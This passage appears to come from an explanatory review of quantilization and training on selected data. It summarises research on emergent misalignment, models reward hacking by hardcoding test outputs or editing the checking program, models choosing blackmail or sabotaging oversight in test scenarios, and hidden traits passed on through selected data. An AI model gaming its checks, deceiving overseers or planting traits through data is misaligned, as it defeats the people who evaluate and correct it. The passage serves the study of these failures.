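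The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, they were somewhat worse than the imitator. In Hopper, the quantilizer with p = 0.01 was much better than the imitator, but those with larger values of p improved little on it. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks", but this holds in all three tasks only for the reinforcement-learning baseline.

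Video Pinball was also the only task for which Carey's theory gives quantilizers a guarantee, because its hidden reward is never above zero. The method did best on other tasks, which doesn't contradict the theory because the guarantee only sets a minimum for an exact quantilizer and doesn't imply an improvement on imitation.

Hopper suited the method for a different reason. Human recordings with more forward lean also tended to have better true performance, so the wrong scorer picked out good demonstrations, even though the results were disastrous when an agent maximized its score.

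In Mountain Car and Hopper, stricter selection at least raised the score that Carey selected for. In Video Pinball it had no clear effect even on that score. The networks may have copied the pinball recordings too loosely for the choice of recordings to matter.

The Hopper networks also show how easily a trained network can leave the base distribution. Players could push each of the robot's three joints with a force of −1, 0 or +1, so only 27 combinations were possible. The networks predicted how likely each force was and then applied the average. If players pushed a joint forward 60% of the time and backward 40% of the time, the network would apply a force of 0.2, which no player could have entered. Such an action has a base probability of zero even when p = 1, so Carey's theory puts no limit on the harm it might do. The averaging evidently did no great damage in this case, since the method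 got its best result on Hopper.

### What a network learns from exploits

The departures matter more when they follow a pattern in the selected data. Replaying an exploit repeats its harm, and the cost bound limits how often this happens. Training on exploits can also change how a network behaves in unrelated situations.

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad example. Betley and colleagues discovered that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave stereotypically malicious answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on intentionally insecure code. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect under other conditions, including reinforcement learning on models that reason before answering.

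A network could in principle learn only the narrow behaviour. Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, produced such a network by adding a KL divergence penalty during training. Without the penalty, the network becomes generally misaligned. They found that general misalignment fits the training data better than the narrow behaviour and is more robust to small changes in the network.

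The misbehaviour is also easy to miss in a short test because it varies across test questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) reported this variation in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* and found that a model's internal activations on a question before the narrow training could help predict how it would answer afterwards.

A bad scorer is more likely to select exploits than insecure code, and the evidence on exploits is mixed. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes training GPT-4o on examples of reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the intended task. The model gave no misaligned answers on the main test, but an internal feature that the researchers associate with a toxic persona was more active than in a comparison model trained without hacking. A version of o3-mini that had learned to reward hack also sabotaged oversight more often than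 its comparison model.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a stronger effect in Llama-3.3-70B. Jose and Stastny trained it by reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass by cheating. Its instructions hinted that it could end the program before any test ran or write the expected outputs into the code. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time.

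Jose and Stastny then measured ten kinds of misbehaviour unrelated to coding tests. In one scenario, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that detects misalignment. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Misalignment rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where they never learned to.

The effect depended on how the training presented the cheating. When the instructions described cheating as acceptable in this case, the models still learned to cheat, but they scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned it. Jose and Stastny also tried to give models this view beforehand by training them on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as useful to developers. These models spoke favourably of reward hacking, yet after they learned to cheat, their average misalignment scores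 were 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models without the documents. Since the same exploits can have different effects, operators can't calculate the harm from the number of exploits in the training data.

### Cheating that appears later

Those models learned to cheat by trial and error. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied a case closer to filtered demonstrations. They collected about 16,000 attempts by OpenAI's o4-mini at an arithmetic puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. The model could also edit the program that checked its answer, and sometimes did so when it failed to find a solution.

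Khalifa and colleagues kept all 15,599 attempts that passed the check. About 1.2% of these were cheats. The kept attempts were about 97% of the total (p ≈ 0.97 in a quantilizer's terms), so the filter can hardly have made cheating more common. They trained other models to imitate the kept attempts, then trained those models further by reinforcement learning with the same fallible check as the reward.

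Right after imitation, the models almost never cheated, but several began to within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, eventually cheated on 96.3% of puzzles when it always chose its most likely output. It did not learn to cheat from the same reinforcement learning without the imitation stage. When the researchers removed the cheats before imitation, cheating stayed near zero throughout.

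The cheating also spread to other tasks. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, the share of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions passing the visible tests that did so by cheating rose from 3% to 38%. Models cheated on HumanEval by writing the expected answers into their code, rather than by replacing the checking program as the model had on the puzzle.

The cost bound doesn't cover the later reinforcement learning, which doesn't cap reweighting factors. But the result shows that a safety test right after imitation can miss a tendency the model has already picked up from the selected data. Some models were more susceptible than others, and Llama-3.1-8B never learned to cheat.

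A stricter quantilizer could make the problem worse. At p = 0.1, a scorer that favours cheats could raise their share of the training data from 1.2% to 12%. In a separate experiment, Khalifa and colleagues fixed the training set at 2,000 examples and varied the share of cheats. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-3B cheated about 19% of the time when 5% of the examples were cheats, and about half the time when 10% or 20% were.

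### Traits from data that look harmless

A reviewer could remove exploits like these before training, but a scorer can also change a network's behaviour by selecting examples that a reviewer would find nothing wrong with. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) started with an ordinary preference dataset, in which each entry has a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. They gave a language model a hidden instruction, such as to respond in Spanish, and scored each entry by how much the instruction strengthened the model's preference for the preferred answer. They then kept the top-scoring fraction and trained a second model on it without the instruction.

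The second model answered in Spanish, although the dataset contained no Spanish. If the operators had replayed answers from the selected entries instead, a Spanish answer would have been impossible, because reweighting cannot raise a probability of zero. The cost bound holds for replayed answers even if an adversary designs the scorer, but it is not guaranteed for a network trained on the selected entries.

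In lecture notes on this work, Syla and Li (2026) explain how harmless entries can add up. They treat each entry as a direction in a high-dimensional space, and training moves the model roughly along the sum of these directions. Most entries correlate slightly with any given instruction, positively or negatively, and the scorer picks those with the largest positive correlation.

For example, suppose each selected entry is a step of length 1, of which 0.01 points towards the instructed behaviour and the rest points in a random direction, so that no single entry would look suspicious. After 100 entries, the random parts add up to a distance of about 10 and the consistent parts to 1. After 25,000 entries, the random parts add up to about 158 and the consistent parts to 250.

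In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) repeated the experiment with instructions to be sycophantic or to be an evil AI. They kept 25,000 of 740,000 entries, so selection made no entry more than about 30 times as likely. They cut every answer to its first 20 tokens. They trained five models on each selection, four of them unrelated to the scoring model. Models trained on the selected entries showed more of the intended trait than models trained on 25,000 random entries, so the selection must have caused the change.

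Both experiments trained the models to favour one answer over another, not to imitate selected demonstrations. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of training. A neutral model wrote five number sequences for each prompt, and a judge instructed to love a certain animal chose among them. Imitating the judge's picks raised the model's preference for that animal by 0.9 to 2.0 points on the paper's measure. Training it to favour the best pick over the worst raised the preference by 0.3 to 9.5 points, depending on the animal.

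The effect of imitation was therefore small, but it could accumulate. The researchers also trained models on the sequences that the judge ranked lowest. After a second round of imitation, the gap between the two kinds of model had widened for all three animals. The main experiments used the judge's internal probabilities. The effects were weaker and less consistent when the judge instead chose between answers by writing its verdict.

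Researchers disagree about how robust such effects are. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied models that acquire a preference from number sequences written by another model with that preference. They mostly used LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added parameters. One model named wolves in 50.4% of answers when it had the same general instructions as in training and in 12.9% when it had none, compared with 8.9% before training. The effect disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters.

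A reply on LessWrong, *subliminal learning happens at every rank*, reports that the effect returns with better settings and more data. With up to a million examples, training all the parameters also transferred the preference. So a small experiment that finds no effect is weak evidence about a large training run.

Reading the entries one at a time is not enough either. Syla and Li conclude that anyone auditing a dataset also has to consider the combined effect of its entries.

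Hu and colleagues propose doing so by searching for the written instruction that would make the untrained model fit the data best. For almost all the models they tested, at least one of three searches produced an instruction that revealed the hidden trait, while searches on random data almost always produced generic instructions. They tested the method only on datasets built to have hidden effects, so it may not detect effects that arise by accident.

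### Selecting at run time instead

Operators can avoid training on selected data by leaving the imitator unchanged and selecting among its outputs whenever they need an answer. The finite-sample argument then applies, so the expected cost is at most 1/p times the imitator's expected cost. The imitator's errors still affect the cost, but the scorer's choices can't add to those errors because no network is trained on them.

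If Magistrali and colleagues had used the judge's picks directly, each number sequence would have been at most five times as likely as before, and the model's preference among animals would have stayed the same. The preference changed only because they trained the model on the picks.

The disadvantage of selecting at run time is that each answer takes more computation. With p = 0.1, the system has to generate and score at least ten candidates per answer, and with p = 0.01 at least 100. A service that answers a million questions a day at p = 0.01 would need at least 100 million candidates a day. A company that trains on filtered demonstrations scores its recordings once and then generates a single answer to each question. The service could reduce its computation by training the imitator to reproduce the answers selected at run time, but that would bring back the gap between the selected answers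 and those the trained network produces.

Run-time selection also requires candidates that the operators can discard without consequences. A chatbot can write ten answers and show the user only one. But an agent that carries out ten plans on real files to see which works best has done the harm of all ten, which on average is ten times the imitator's base cost. The operators would have to score the plans before the agent carries any out, or test them on a copy of the system.

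A poor scorer still makes the selected answers less useful. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* reports experiments in which true reward fell more sharply as the number of candidates grew if the scorer had learned from less data or from labels with errors. In some cases, selection reduced true reward from the start. Operators who discover such a problem can immediately replace the scorer or return to p = 1, because the imitator has not changed. If they had trained a network on the selected answers, they would have to retrain it from an earlier version.
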